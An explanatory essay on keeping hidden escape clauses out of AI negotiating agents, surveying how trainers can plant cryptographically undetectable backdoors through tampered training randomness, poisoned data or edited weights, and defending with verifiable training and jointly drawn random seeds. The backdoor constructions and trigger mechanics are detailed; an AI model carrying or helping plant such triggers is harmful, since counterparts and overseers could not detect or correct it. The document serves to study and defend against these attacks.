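# Joint and verifiable training as protection against escape clauses planted in AI policies

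## How a trained policy can hide an escape clause

In game theory, an actor makes a commitment by binding itself to a course of action so that backing out is impossible or carries a penalty. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of the dangers of AI systems interacting, calls a commitment credible when other actors believe it will hold. AI agents could serve as commitment devices. For example, a firm could fix the program that will act for it, and others could plan around that program.

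If the program is a neural network, its behaviour comes from training on examples, not from rules that a programmer wrote. Whoever trained the network may have hidden an escape clause in it that releases the firm from its commitment, and the other parties may be unable to find it even by inspecting the network closely. Two methods aim to keep such a clause out of the network: verifiable training, in which the trainer has to show how the network was trained, and joint training, in which the parties do some or all of the training together.

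### Two firms and a negotiating network

Firm A sells components to firm B, and both use AI agents to negotiate. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* (2026) reports that companies already use agents to negotiate supplier contracts. In *Project Deal* (2026), an experiment the AI company Anthropic ran with 69 of its employees, agents acted for both buyers and sellers. They closed 186 deals over real goods, and no human stepped in once trading had begun.

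B wants A's prices and delivery dates to hold after B has made plans that depend on them. A written contract covers only the cases its drafters foresaw, whereas an agent can respond to conditions that nobody listed. So A commits to a fixed network that is meant to keep to the agreed terms even when the market moves against A. B fears that the network reacts to a signal only A knows, such as a pattern in the last digits of a market price supplied by A's own data feed. The network would keep to the terms on every other input, but when it received the signal it would cancel the order and give a stock shortage as the reason.

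In machine learning, a policy is a rule that assigns an action to each situation. A's fixed network is a *committed policy*, A is the *committer*, and B is the *counterpart*. An *escape clause* is hidden behaviour that lets someone depart from the commitment, and a *trigger* is the input, or change to an input, that activates it. Machine-learning researchers call the trigger and the hidden behaviour together a *backdoor*. The person who planted the backdoor may be an engineer or contractor acting without A's authority, in which case A has been cheated too.

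B might not notice afterwards that it had been exploited. In two of its four markets, Anthropic randomly assigned each person a stronger or a weaker model to represent them. The stronger model sold the same item for $2.68 more, where the median price was $12. Yet people rated the fairness of their deals almost the same whichever model had represented them, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale. The parallel is loose, because the price gap came from ability and not from a trigger. Still, a firm that loses out through an escape clause may well blame hard bargaining.

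### What a training run consists of

A neural network is a formula (its architecture) with a very large set of adjustable numbers (its weights). Training is a search for weights that make the formula do something useful.

A begins with the architecture and the code that will carry out the search. It then needs data, such as records of past or simulated negotiations, and an objective that measures how far the network's outputs fall short of what A wants. For the negotiating network, the objective would penalise departures from agreed terms.

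Training also involves random choices. Trainers pick the weights' starting values at random because, as Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors* explains, networks without that initial randomness tend to get stuck in poor configurations. The order of the examples is usually random too. A program can derive all these choices from a *seed*, a short random string fed into a deterministic generator, so that the same seed always gives the same choices.

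The rest is one operation, repeated a great many times. The code takes a small batch of examples, works out how the score would change if each weight moved slightly, and shifts the weights in the direction that improves the score. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, a proposal for certifying training runs, describe each update as a function:

(θᵢ₊₁, sᵢ₊₁) = f(θᵢ, sᵢ, dᵢ)

Here θᵢ denotes the weights before the update, dᵢ the batch of data, sᵢ the optimizer state carried from one step to the next, and f the update rule. The run starts from θ₀ and s₀. The weights after the last update are the final weights, which together with the architecture make up the policy that A deploys.

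*OVIG* (2026) describes a scheme for checking training that a model's owner hands to a provider. Before the provider starts, the owner must specify the run by publishing the starting weights, the dataset, the training procedure, the number of steps and the other details needed to repeat it, including the randomness and the numerical settings. Even then, honest runs on different hardware can produce slightly different numbers.

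A may not want to show B its data or its weights. It can still bind itself to a particular version of them with a *hash commitment*, a short cryptographic fingerprint of a file that does not reveal the file's contents. If A later changes a single weight, the fingerprint no longer matches, and A cannot feasibly construct a different file that fits the old one. A hash commitment is not a commitment in the game theorist's sense, because it only ties A to a file, and a file with a trigger in it also has a valid fingerprint.

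### Why looking at the weights may not help

Suppose A discloses everything to B, including the weights. Game theorists have studied agents that read one another's source code before deciding whether to cooperate. In some of these models, an agent cooperates once it can prove that the other will reciprocate. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) reviews this work and its unsolved problems of exploitation and fragility. But the approach depends on being able to prove what the code will do, which is seldom possible when the policy is a list of weights.

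A stronger reason for doubt comes from Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), who proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a trainer can backdoor certain simple networks so that no efficient algorithm can tell them from cleanly trained ones. The proof rests on standard cryptographic assumptions, like those that protect encrypted messages, and holds even if the inspector has all the weights, the training data and the random numbers used in training. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, extended the result to a class of deep networks whose clean and backdoored weights are so close statistically that even unlimited computing power hardly helps to tell them apart. The white-box proofs cover networks in which some weights keep their initial random values, and A's network may not be of that kind. Inspecting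 A's network may therefore still work, but B has no guarantee that a network that passes inspection has no backdoor, and it would want one before staking its production plans on the result.

### Where a trigger can enter

The trainer's random choices are the least conspicuous place to plant an escape clause. Bogdanov and colleagues follow the honest training procedure except in how the trainer generates the random numbers in the first layer. If A did this, B could check the data, the code and every update and find nothing wrong.

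A could also plant the clause through the training data or the objective. It might add examples in which a certain pattern precedes a broken promise, or write an objective that rewards breaking the promise when the pattern appears. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, calls attacks at the training stage poisoning, and lists control over data, labels and source code among attackers' powers. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, a policy study of backdoors and hidden loyalties, rate poisoned data as the main route of attack. A writes its own filters, so it would not have to smuggle examples past a developer's filters, as many of the attackers they consider must.

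A can also declare one training run and carry out another. The published recipe is harmless, but somewhere among the many updates A adds unlisted batches or replaces the result of an update with its own numbers. Liu and Sharma allow for an adversary with this much freedom, who controls the training script, the data pipeline, the memory and the storage.

Finally, A can train honestly and edit the network afterwards. Banerjee and Aarne give direct changes to the weights a low priority because crude ones, such as setting weights to zero or adding noise, show up in a comparison with saved copies. They worry more about an attacker who swaps in a different model. Their ranking does not apply well to a committer who carefully edits its own network. Goldwasser and colleagues' second construction adds a backdoor to any finished classifier (a network that sorts inputs into categories) without access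 to the training data. Without the key, someone who can only try inputs will never find one on which the altered version behaves differently. Someone who inspects the network itself might see that A has added something, so this method is weaker than tampering with the randomness.

### What firm B needs

B needs four things, each to block one way of planting an escape clause: agreed inputs, randomness that nobody chose, a training run carried out faithfully, and assurance that the policy A deploys uses the final weights.

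Even if B has followed the whole training run and found no problem, B also needs to know that the network answering its messages is the one the run produced. Liu and Sharma treat this as a separate condition. Their verifier must reject a trainer whose final weights do not appear in the training record, even if every recorded update is valid. For deployment, Banerjee and Aarne propose periodically comparing the model in service with a reference hash, ideally through a hardware-enforced channel. Otherwise A, which runs the server, could report whatever hash B expects. The comparison must cover the system prompt as well as the weights, because many agents receive this standing instruction before any message, and a malicious prompt could itself contain the trigger.

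Now suppose the link holds. The final weights are still only as good as the run that produced them, so B has to know that the run followed the declared procedure. In Liu and Sharma's notation, B wants the number of invalid updates to be zero:

I = |{ i : (θᵢ₊₁, sᵢ₊₁) ≠ f(θᵢ, sᵢ, dᵢ) }| = 0

or, failing that, a high probability of catching A when it is not. This is a good deal harder than checking a finished file. The weights change at every step, so there is no stable hash to compare them with, and Banerjee and Aarne expect that a full record of every step would create major storage bottlenecks. Because honest hardware disagrees in the last digits, the "≠" in the formula has to mean "differs by more than some margin", and A can try to work inside the margin. B could in principle repeat the whole run, but according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) the resources for developing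 a leading general-purpose system from scratch now cost hundreds of millions of dollars. A negotiating network may be far cheaper. It may also be a leading system with some extra training on top.

If A planted its trigger in the starting weights θ₀, the trigger is there even when no update is invalid (I = 0). Liu and Sharma give their verifier the full starting state, so it knows what the starting weights were but not how A arrived at them. Disclosure does not close this gap. The backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues stay hidden even after the trainer reveals its random numbers, so B needs to know where those numbers came from.

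That leaves the architecture, the code, the data and the objective. If A alone chooses them, a run that follows them exactly may still train in the escape clause. B therefore has to accept them before the run starts, and A has to fix them at that point, for instance with a hash commitment. B may still fail to recognise a poisoned dataset, and no check on the execution would reveal the poisoning.

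### How this differs from ordinary outsourcing

Most research on dishonest trainers involves a customer and a supplier. In Goldwasser and colleagues' example, a bank pays an outside company to train a network that approves or refuses loans. The company hides a backdoor in the network, then sells applicants the secret of how to alter a few digits of their application. The company is the *trainer*, the party that runs the computation, and the bank would like to be a *verifier*, the party that checks it. A and B have the same two roles but different interests and abilities.

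A may want B to succeed. A gains nothing from a commitment that B doubts, so an honest A has reason to open its records and pay for proof. Verified training takes the trainer considerably more work than the honest algorithm requires, which Goldwasser and colleagues count as a drawback, but a large enough contract could cover that work. However, a dishonest A has just as much reason to look helpful, so B learns little from A's eagerness and needs a procedure that a dishonest A would probably fail.

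A also knows more than B. Verified training suits the case where the bank knows exactly what network it wants and lacks only the computers. Goldwasser and colleagues call the problem considerably harder when the supplier also provides the expertise, and they leave it to future work. A and B are in this harder case because A designed the negotiating network, chose the data and understands what the settings do. B may therefore end up approving a recipe that it cannot judge.

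A company that rents out computing power can cheat by billing for a long run and doing a short one, and a check can succeed against that fraud by making it cost as much as the work. But A has a different motive. If the escape clause is valuable enough, A could pay for both the honest run and a second one with the trigger in it, so proof that A spent heavily on training doesn't prove that A was honest. Liu and Sharma's formal model fits A better because it limits the malicious trainer only to feasible computation that cannot break the hashes and signatures, and doesn't assume that the trainer wants to save money.

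The last difference is that B is no more trustworthy than A. NIST points out that in federated learning, where many participants contribute updates to a shared model, one of them can corrupt the model for all. The same risk arises as soon as B helps train A's network. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest, as one remedy for tampered randomness, that the verifier supply the random numbers. That works for the bank, which will own the classifier and has no reason to sabotage it. But B could hide a trigger of its own in the starting weights of A's agent and use it later to extract a lower price, so the random numbers have to come from a procedure that neither firm controls.

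## Undetectable triggers and where they enter training

Goldwasser and colleagues use "undetectable" in the cryptographic sense, meaning that no efficient test can find the backdoor, including tests nobody has invented yet. Security researchers often use the word more loosely, for a backdoor that current detectors miss but a better one may well find a year later. Firm B needs the stricter definition because it has to decide whether to put its effort into inspecting A's network or into controlling how A trains it.

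### What "undetectable" means

The definition involves three algorithms. In the simplest case the network is a classifier that answers +1 or −1.

- Train is the honest procedure. It takes data and a size parameter n, and returns a classifier h.
- Backdoor is the dishonest trainer's procedure. It returns a classifier h̃ together with a secret, the backdoor key.
- Activate takes an input x and the key, and returns an input x′ close to x for which h̃(x′) = −h̃(x).

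The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test T can tell which of the two procedures produced a network. Formally, for every T whose running time is polynomial in n,

|Pr[T(h) = 1] − Pr[T(h̃) = 1]| is negligible in n,

which means that the gap eventually falls below 1/n, 1/n², 1/n³ and every other inverse power of n. For black-box undetectability, T may only submit inputs and look at the outputs. For white-box undetectability, T also reads the architecture and all the weights.

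T can measure accuracy, so a backdoored network that passes must be about as accurate as an honest one, and triggered inputs must be extremely rare in ordinary data. B's usual acceptance tests would therefore not reveal the backdoor. The definition also compares two ways of producing networks and can't be used to judge a single network. Whether A's network looks suspicious depends on Train. If A alone decides what counts as honest training, it can pick a procedure whose honest results already look strange.

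### A signature check beside the network

The backdoor that Goldwasser and colleagues add to a finished classifier uses digital signatures. The holder of a secret signing key can attach to any message a short string that everyone can verify with a public key and nobody else can forge. The backdoored network reads part of its input as a message (w, y) and another part as a signature σ:

h̃(w, y, σ) = (−1)^y if σ is a valid signature on (w, y), and h(w, y, σ) otherwise.

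This would let A choose the network's answer by choosing y. The number of input coordinates A had to alter would be at most the signature's length in bits plus one. B could not trigger the clause even after watching A use it a hundred times, a property that Goldwasser and colleagues call non-replicability. Even with the weights, B could not find an input on which h̃ and h differ.

Further training would not help B much either. The signature check never activates on an input that B can construct, so in most natural versions ordinary training steps do not change the check's weights. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that a trainer can rebuild any network as three copies with a majority vote. A small change to any one weight then has no effect on the output, so gradient-based training does not change the network.

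But the proof covers only black-box tests, and B does not need to recognise the signature check in the weights to catch it. A adds the check after training, so the deployed network does not match the output of the declared run. B will detect the change if it can verify both the run and that A deploys its result.

### Changing only the random draw

Goldwasser and colleagues' other construction leaves no such mismatch. It concerns random Fourier features, a method that Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht introduced in 2007, which trains a network with one hidden layer:

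h(x) = sign( Σᵢ wᵢ · cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ)) )

Each gᵢ is a Gaussian vector (a list of independent draws from the standard bell curve), each bᵢ is a random number between 0 and 1, and ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ is the inner product, the sum of the products of matching coordinates. The trainer draws the gᵢ and bᵢ once and keeps them fixed, so training adjusts only the wᵢ.

A dishonest trainer picks a secret vector ω and draws the gᵢ from a different distribution. It matches the Gaussian in every direction at right angles to ω, but ⟨gᵢ, ω⟩ always lands very close to a half-integer such as 1/2, 3/2 or 5/2. The vectors therefore lie in thin parallel layers, and mathematicians call the distribution "Gaussian pancakes". Adding ω to an input now has a drastic effect:

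cos(2π(⟨g, x + ω⟩ + b)) = cos(2π(⟨g, x⟩ + b) + 2π⟨g, ω⟩) ≈ −cos(2π(⟨g, x⟩ + b))

because 2π times a half-integer is an odd multiple of π, and a shift by an odd multiple of π reverses the sign of a cosine. Every term in the sum changes sign at once. So the classifier's answer flips, whatever weights wᵢ the training found, as long as x did not lie right on the boundary between the two answers.

In two or three dimensions B could plot the gᵢ and see the layers. With hundreds of dimensions B does not know which direction to look from, and from nearly every direction the layers blur into a smooth bell curve. In 2021 Joan Bruna, Oded Regev, Min Jae Song and Yi Tang proved that an efficient way of telling such layers from true Gaussian draws would yield an efficient quantum algorithm for finding nearly shortest vectors in lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The algorithm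 would work on every lattice. Cryptographers base encryption meant to withstand quantum computers on the assumption that no such algorithm exists. Nobody has proved the assumption, but an efficient and reliable detector would disprove it.

A runs the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the distribution from which the random numbers are drawn. Goldwasser and colleagues propose three remedies, each of which puts the draw under some outside control. They also show how to plant a similar trigger in one-layer networks with ReLU units, which pass positive values on and set negative ones to zero. The weights of these networks vary slightly more along one secret direction, which involves only a few coordinates. Finding such a direction is the sparse PCA problem, and computer scientists have evidence that it is also hard.

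The pancake trigger has weaknesses as an escape clause. Activate only adds ω to an input, so anyone who obtains one input and its triggered version can subtract one from the other to recover the key and reuse it. The hidden layer also stays fixed after it is drawn, whereas most networks train every layer. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a white-box trigger in the starting weights would survive training of every layer.

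Bogdanov and colleagues report a more damaging weakness, which Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn pointed out to them. Someone without the key can efficiently construct inputs that fool the network more strongly than the trigger does. This must also hold for honest networks of the same kind, since otherwise anyone could use the search to distinguish them from backdoored ones, which the proof rules out. A would gain nothing from this trigger that it could not get by searching an honest network for such inputs, and B could run the same search.

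### A planted vector in a deep network

Bogdanov and colleagues wanted a backdoor that gives its holder a power nobody else has. They consider networks of the form

M(x) = g(Ax)

where x is a list of n whole numbers from a bounded range, A is a random Gaussian matrix with m rows and n columns, and g stands for all the later layers. Since m is much smaller than n, the first layer compresses the input. Compression by a random matrix is a standard tool because it roughly preserves the distances between data points. The trainer freezes A and trains g.

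The secret is a vector z with n entries, each +1 or −1. In an honest network, the inner product of a row of A with z typically has a size of about √n. In the backdoored network the rows follow the same Gaussian distribution, restricted to rows whose inner product with z is at most κ√n for some tiny κ. Then Az is almost zero, and for every input x

M(x + z) = g(Ax + Az) ≈ g(Ax) = M(x).

The inputs x and x + z differ in every coordinate, yet the network gives nearly the same output for both. Bogdanov and colleagues call such a pair a colliding example. Apart from this draw, training follows the honest procedure.

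The planted matrix looks ordinary because honest matrices also contain vectors like z. There are 2ⁿ candidate vectors, and the chance that all m rows nearly cancel a given one is roughly κᵐ, so an honest matrix should contain at least one such vector as long as κ is not much below 2^(−n/m). Planting z weights each matrix's probability in exact proportion to the number of such vectors it contains. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that this number varies little from one matrix to the next, so planting changes the distribution of matrices only slightly.

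They measure it by the total variation distance between honest and backdoored weights, which is the largest gap that any test, however long it ran, could achieve between how often it flags backdoored networks and how often it flags honest ones. The distance is at most about √(m/n), up to a logarithmic factor. They also show that this bound is nearly tight, because a quick test achieves about the same gap. The test adds up the squares of the entries of A, and in a backdoored network the total is slightly too small because each row has lost almost all of its length in the direction of z. If m/n is 1/100 and constants are ignored, a test that flagged 45% of honest networks might flag 55% of backdoored ones. That gap is not negligible in the cryptographic sense, but B has only one network to test and could hardly turn down a contract on such evidence.

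To measure what the key is worth, Bogdanov and colleagues compare the closest collision that an efficient outsider can find with the one that z provides. The ratio, which they call the backdoor's strength, is at least about

2^(n/m) / (√(nm) · β)

where β measures how unevenly the later layers stretch distances. Strength thus grows exponentially with the compression ratio n/m. The proof again assumes that lattice problems are hard. An outsider with unlimited time could simply try all the candidates and find z.

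### The experiments

Bogdanov and colleagues tested the claim about outsiders on a single layer with n = 100 and m = 10, 20 and 30. The planted vector gave Az a length between 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ and 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁰, while the best vectors from three search algorithms gave lengths between 0.03 and 0.36. The holder of the planted vector could therefore make Az roughly a billion times shorter than the searches did.

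That is far more than the theorem guarantees. For these sizes 2^(n/m) is about 1,000 at most, and only about 10 when m = 30. The extra strength comes from a κ so small that a tester with unlimited computing power could tell the planted matrix from an honest one. Bogdanov and colleagues think it plausible that efficient tests still fail, but leave the question open. A standard test for bell-curve data found nothing odd in the rows, though it is weak at detecting this kind of structure. They also tried LLL, a classic algorithm for finding short lattice vectors, which recovers z when the collision is too tight. They ran it only up to n = 50 and expect rounding errors to defeat it beyond that. The billion-to-one figure therefore reflects a few known methods on a very small layer, and someone may find a better method.

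They also built a working network for Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 small greyscale pictures of clothing. The network turns each picture into a list of numbers, placing similar garments close together. A simple classifier on top of it reached about 89% accuracy, against at most 84% for purely linear models. With the planted first layer, the network placed a picture of an ankle boot and its visibly altered version much closer together than two different ankle boots. To keep the altered pixels within the permitted range, they had to make all the pictures greyer, which lowered accuracy to about 86.5%.

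The demonstration shows that the required architecture can do useful work, but not that a backdoor at that size is provably hidden. The first layer has m = 256 and n = 784, so √(m/n) is about 0.57. The strength formula then gives a value far below 1, and the later layers reduce it further. Both formulas leave out constants, and Bogdanov and colleagues leave precise estimates for actual network sizes to future work. Still, the guarantee only becomes useful at much higher compression.

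### What the planted vector would give firm A

The theorem applies only to networks whose first layer is Gaussian and frozen, whose inputs are whole numbers in a bounded range, and whose later layers are bi-Lipschitz, which means that they neither stretch nor shrink distances too much. The last condition rules out any later layer that compresses. A classifier has to compress its result into a few categories, and a policy that chooses among a few actions has to do the same. The demonstration network therefore produces a long list of numbers and does not classify the pictures itself.

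This should not reassure B much. Bogdanov and colleagues need the ban on shrinking distances only to prove that outsiders cannot find collisions of their own, not to hide the backdoor. If two distributions of first layers are nearly identical, applying the same training to both cannot make them easier to tell apart, whatever the later layers look like. This also holds if training changes the first layer. B still gets no better evidence from the weights, but A then has no proof that its trigger still works.

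The planted vector z also gives A little power to break the agreement. The signature construction would let A dictate the network's answer, but z only lets A make the network ignore one particular pattern of change in its input. Suppose the agreed policy sends B more parts when B's order figures rise. If the input happened to change exactly along z, the network's output would stay the same despite the rise. But the pattern involves every input coordinate, and B supplies some of them, so A can't produce the pattern alone. One question Bogdanov and colleagues leave open is whether a trainer could plant stronger forms of control with the same kind of guarantee.

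They also suggest that a trainer could use z to prove that it trained the network, since nobody else could have found z. An honest A might therefore want to plant such a vector as a mark of ownership, and B could not tell it from an escape clause.

### Backdoors added after training

Other researchers have looked for undetectable triggers in the kinds of network used in practice. The three constructions below all act on the network after training.

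*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) assumes that every trainer, honest or not, obfuscates its network before releasing it. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it behaves as before but nobody can understand the code. A has a respectable reason to want this, since it protects trade secrets and training data. Under that assumption, a trainer can backdoor any network so that the trigger is both white-box undetectable and non-replicable, and the paper extends the method to language models. The proof requires indistinguishability obfuscation, a very strong form that Bogdanov and colleagues describe as far from practical. An obfuscated network would otherwise look strange, but it looks normal here because Train itself includes obfuscation. B can refuse to accept a recipe that ends with that step.

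In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) change some of the weights in the last, fully connected layers of an already trained image classifier. They add a small component along a secret sparse direction, and random noise to hide it. Across nine combinations of architecture and dataset, the trigger worked on average on 61% to nearly 100% of inputs, and accuracy on ordinary images fell by 0.2 to 9 percentage points. Three published detectors did little better than guessing.

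Their proof shows that telling the backdoored network apart from a copy of the original that has received only the noise is as hard as sparse PCA. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, object that training does not naturally produce the noisy copy. The objection may not matter much to someone who downloads a network from a public repository and has nothing to compare it with. It matters a great deal for A and B, because if the declared recipe has no final step that adds noise, B can detect the change just by seeing that the deployed weights differ from those at the end of the run.

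Eggen and colleagues' own method uses directions that the network has already learned. Any classifier that separates deer from horses must contain some internal direction that leads from one to the other. They amplify such a direction by changing the output layer, then search for a small alteration to the image that pushes a deer along it. Across sixteen tests on everyday and medical images, the trigger succeeded 85% to 100% of the time, but the backdoor's contribution varied widely. For one pair of blood cell types, the altered images never fooled the clean network and fooled the backdoored one 89% of the time. For one pair of tissue types, they fooled the clean network 96% of the time and the backdoored one 100%. Eggen and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that the backdoor is undetectable when the inspector cannot train a clean network for comparison. The conjecture does not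 cover a counterpart that can follow or repeat the training run.

The table sorts the six constructions by where they enter training. The last column assumes B can check the data, the code, every update and the link to the deployed weights, but not the source of the random numbers.

| Entry point | Construction | Guarantee against someone who reads the weights | Would B's check expose it? |
|---|---|---|---|
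| Random draw for the hidden layer | Goldwasser and colleagues, random features | Proved, if lattice problems are hard | No |
| Random draw for the first layer | Bogdanov and colleagues | Proved against all tests, up to a gap of about √(m/n) | No |
| Obfuscation step after training | Kalavasis and colleagues | Proved, if strong obfuscation exists and honest trainers use it | Yes, if it covers the obfuscation |
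| Finished weights, fully connected layers | Choudhary and colleagues | Proved only against a copy with added noise | Yes |
| Finished weights, output layer | Eggen and colleagues | Conjectured | Yes |
| Circuit added to the finished network | Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | None (black-box only) | Yes |

The two constructions that B's check would miss are also the least like a real negotiating agent, which is probably a large language model whose layers all change during training.

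## Drawing the training randomness jointly

Both triggers that B's check would miss depend on A choosing the random numbers. B can therefore block both, without inspecting any weights, by preventing A from choosing those numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues name three ways to do that: the verifier supplies the random numbers, the trainer proves that it sampled them correctly, or several servers, at least one of them honest, flip coins together.

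If B supplied the random numbers, it could plant a trigger of its own, so A would refuse. A proof of correct sampling would not be enough either. A could show that a standard generator produces the starting weights from a particular seed, and B could confirm this by running the generator, but A may have tried many seeds and kept the one that suited it.

Cryptographers had the same worry about a family of elliptic curves that NIST published in 2000. Each curve was generated by hashing a seed, and nobody could say where the seeds came from. *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (Valsorda, 2026) reports that a team from Anthropic traced them in October 2026 to an ordinary random number generator started with the clock time in 1997 and 1998. Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange had described how someone free to choose among 2⁷⁰ seeds (70 bits of freedom) could have aimed for a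 hypothetical class of weak curves. Valsorda puts the actual freedom at barely 30 bits, even if the US National Security Agency had picked the timestamps. That settles the matter, but only after more than two decades of suspicion. A and B would do better with a draw that both can see is fair when it happens.

### A coin flip between two firms

Blum (1981), in *Coin Flipping by Telephone*, imagined a divorced couple, Alice and Bob, who live in different cities and want to toss a coin for the car. Alice picks a whole number x and sends Bob f(x), where f is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Bob guesses whether x is even or odd. Alice then reveals x, and Bob checks it against f(x). Alice can't change x after hearing the guess, and Bob can't tell from f(x) whether x is even or odd. Blum recommended the method for any protocol in which one of two adversaries has to pick random bits but would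 gain by not picking them randomly, which is Firm A's position.

In the version now common, which Choi, Manoj and Bonneau, in *SoK*, call commit-reveal, both sides do the same thing:

1. A draws a random string r_A of, say, 256 bits, and B draws r_B.
2. Each sends the other a hash commitment: c_A = H("A", r_A) and c_B = H("B", r_B).
3. Once both commitments have arrived, each firm reveals its string and checks the other's against the hash.
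4. The seed is s = r_A ⊕ r_B. The symbol ⊕ stands for XOR, which gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they agree.

The hashes include names to prevent B from copying A's commitment. Without them, B could send A's commitment back to A, wait for A to reveal its string, and then reveal the same string. XORing a string with itself gives all zeros, so B would have chosen the seed.

A's training code expands s into the starting weights, the order of the examples, and the sampling noise that varies the network's moves while it practises negotiating. It also uses s to choose which parts of the network to switch off at each step, a technique called dropout that is meant to keep the network from relying too heavily on any one part. The code should expand s with a cryptographic generator, so that no feasible test can distinguish the output from true randomness.

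One honest party is enough to make the seed fair. Suppose A chose r_A strategically and B drew r_B at random. A gets a desired seed s* only if r_B = s* ⊕ r_A, and B draws that value with probability 2⁻²⁵⁶. Every seed is therefore equally likely, whatever A chose. This requires A to fix r_A without knowing r_B, which the hashes ensure. The scheme protects A from B in the same way. A regulator or another customer who suspects that A and B are working together can contribute a third string.

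The honest party also has to choose a string that can't be guessed. If B drew its string from a generator seeded with the time, as happened with the curve seeds, A could try each of the 63 million seconds in a two-year period, hash the string each would produce, and compare the results with c_B. A would then know r_B before sending its own commitment.

A may not want B to know the seed, since it reveals the starting weights and the data order. Blum's original protocol allows for this, because only Alice knows the outcome until she decides to reveal x. A could commit to r_A, receive r_B openly, and show r_A only to an auditor.

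### The party that reveals last

One party has to reveal last, and if B reveals first, A can compute s before it answers and stop responding if it dislikes the result. Choi and colleagues note that this last-revealer attack looks exactly like an honest participant going offline. Blum also saw the problem and proposed that the parties sign their messages so that a judge could make a reluctant party finish.

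*Limits on the Security of Coin Flips* (Cleve, 1986) proves that sending more messages does not eliminate the bias a cheater can cause by quitting early. In the two-party case, the parties try to agree on one random bit over r rounds, and an honest party must output a bit even if the other quits. Each party therefore has a fallback at every stage, which is the bit it would output if the other stopped responding. The two fallbacks are independent before any messages are sent and must agree by the end, so at some point one party's fallback must begin to carry information about the other's. A cheater can compute its own fallback at that point and use it to decide whether to quit now or one round later.

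Cleve lists 4r + 1 such quitting strategies and shows that their average bias is above zero, so at least one of them must bias the coin. In *An Optimally Fair Coin Toss*, Moran, Naor and Segev restate this result as a bias of at least 1/(8r + 2) for protocols in which honest parties always agree, and construct a protocol that comes within about a factor of two of this limit. With 100 rounds, a cheater could shift the probability of heads by at least 0.12 percentage points against any protocol, and by about 0.25 against theirs.

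A and B can avoid Cleve's limit by dropping the rule that the honest party must output a bit. They have not trained anything yet, so B can walk away if A goes silent. But B wants the contract, so it would probably agree to start again after an apparent network failure, and every new start gives A another draw. How much the extra draws help A depends on how rare its preferred seeds are.

### What restarts would buy

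In the attack by Bogdanov and colleagues, a dishonest trainer plants a ±1 vector z by building the first-layer matrix A around it so that Az is close to zero. If a joint coin flip determines the matrix instead, firm A can only pick z beforehand and hope that Az turns out to be close to zero.

For a fixed z, each entry of Az follows a bell curve with variance n. Dividing by √n gives the standard bell curve, whose height at the centre is 1/√(2π), or about 0.4. The chance that an entry lands within κ of zero is therefore about 2κ × 0.4 = 0.8κ when κ is small. The m rows are independent, so the chance that all of them do is

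P ≈ (0.8κ)ᵐ

With κ = 0.01 and m = 10, this is 0.008¹⁰, or about 10⁻²¹. If A forced 1,000 restarts, the probability would be at most 1,000 times as large, or about 10⁻¹⁸.

A trigger with κ = 0.01 would hardly be worth having, because with n = 100 and m = 10 it allows Az a length of up to about 0.3, while the best search that Bogdanov and colleagues ran reached a length of 0.03 without any secret. Their planted vectors correspond to a κ of roughly 10⁻⁹, for which the chance drops to about 10⁻⁹¹.

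Even a fairly drawn matrix of this size has, on average, about a billion vectors that satisfy κ = 0.01. The coin flip only ensures that A knows none of them in advance and has to search for them like any outsider. If A has a better search algorithm or more computers than B, it keeps that advantage.

1,000 restarts give A about 10 bits of freedom, in the units used in the elliptic curve dispute. Hitting an event with probability 10⁻²¹ takes about 70 bits, coincidentally the same number that Bernstein and Lange's technique required.

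Restarts help A more when it wants something common. Suppose one seed in a thousand led to a network slightly too lenient about late deliveries. A thousand draws would include such a seed with a probability of about 63%. However, A would normally have to train the policy to learn how it treats late deliveries, whereas it can check Az instantly. For any outcome A wants, k restarts multiply the chance of finding it by at most k + 1, so B can cap the number of restarts and know the most A could gain from them.

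### Taking away the reason to quit

A and B could each pay a deposit before they commit, and lose it if they fail to reveal. *Good things come to those who wait*, by Bonneau, Bünz and colleagues, gives the cryptocurrency network Ethereum as an example of a system that penalises participants for withholding. A firm planting a vector gains almost nothing from a fresh draw, so a modest deposit should be enough to deter withholding, though a firm whose connection really failed would lose its deposit too. *Commit-Reveal²* (2025) instead randomises the order of the reveals so that nobody can count on going last, but with two firms, one of them still goes last.

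Threshold schemes let other participants recover a missing string. Each participant splits its string into n shares, any t of which are enough to rebuild it. As Bonneau and colleagues explain, t colluding participants can read everyone's strings early, and n − t + 1 can block recovery. This doesn't work for two firms on their own. If t = 1, each can read the other's string before committing to its own, and if t = 2, each can still block the result. So A and B would need to bring in outsiders and trust most of the group.

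A delay function lets the firms draw the seed by themselves. It takes a fixed number of steps that must run one after another, so extra processors don't speed it up much. With a *verifiable* delay function, anyone can check the result quickly. In the version of the Unicorn protocol that Choi and colleagues describe, all participants publish their strings within a set window, and the seed is a hash of the delay function's output on all the strings together. If the window is ten minutes and the computation takes a day, A can't learn in time how its string would affect the seed. Participants don't need to commit to their strings beforehand, they can't spoil the draw by withholding them, and one honest participant is still enough.

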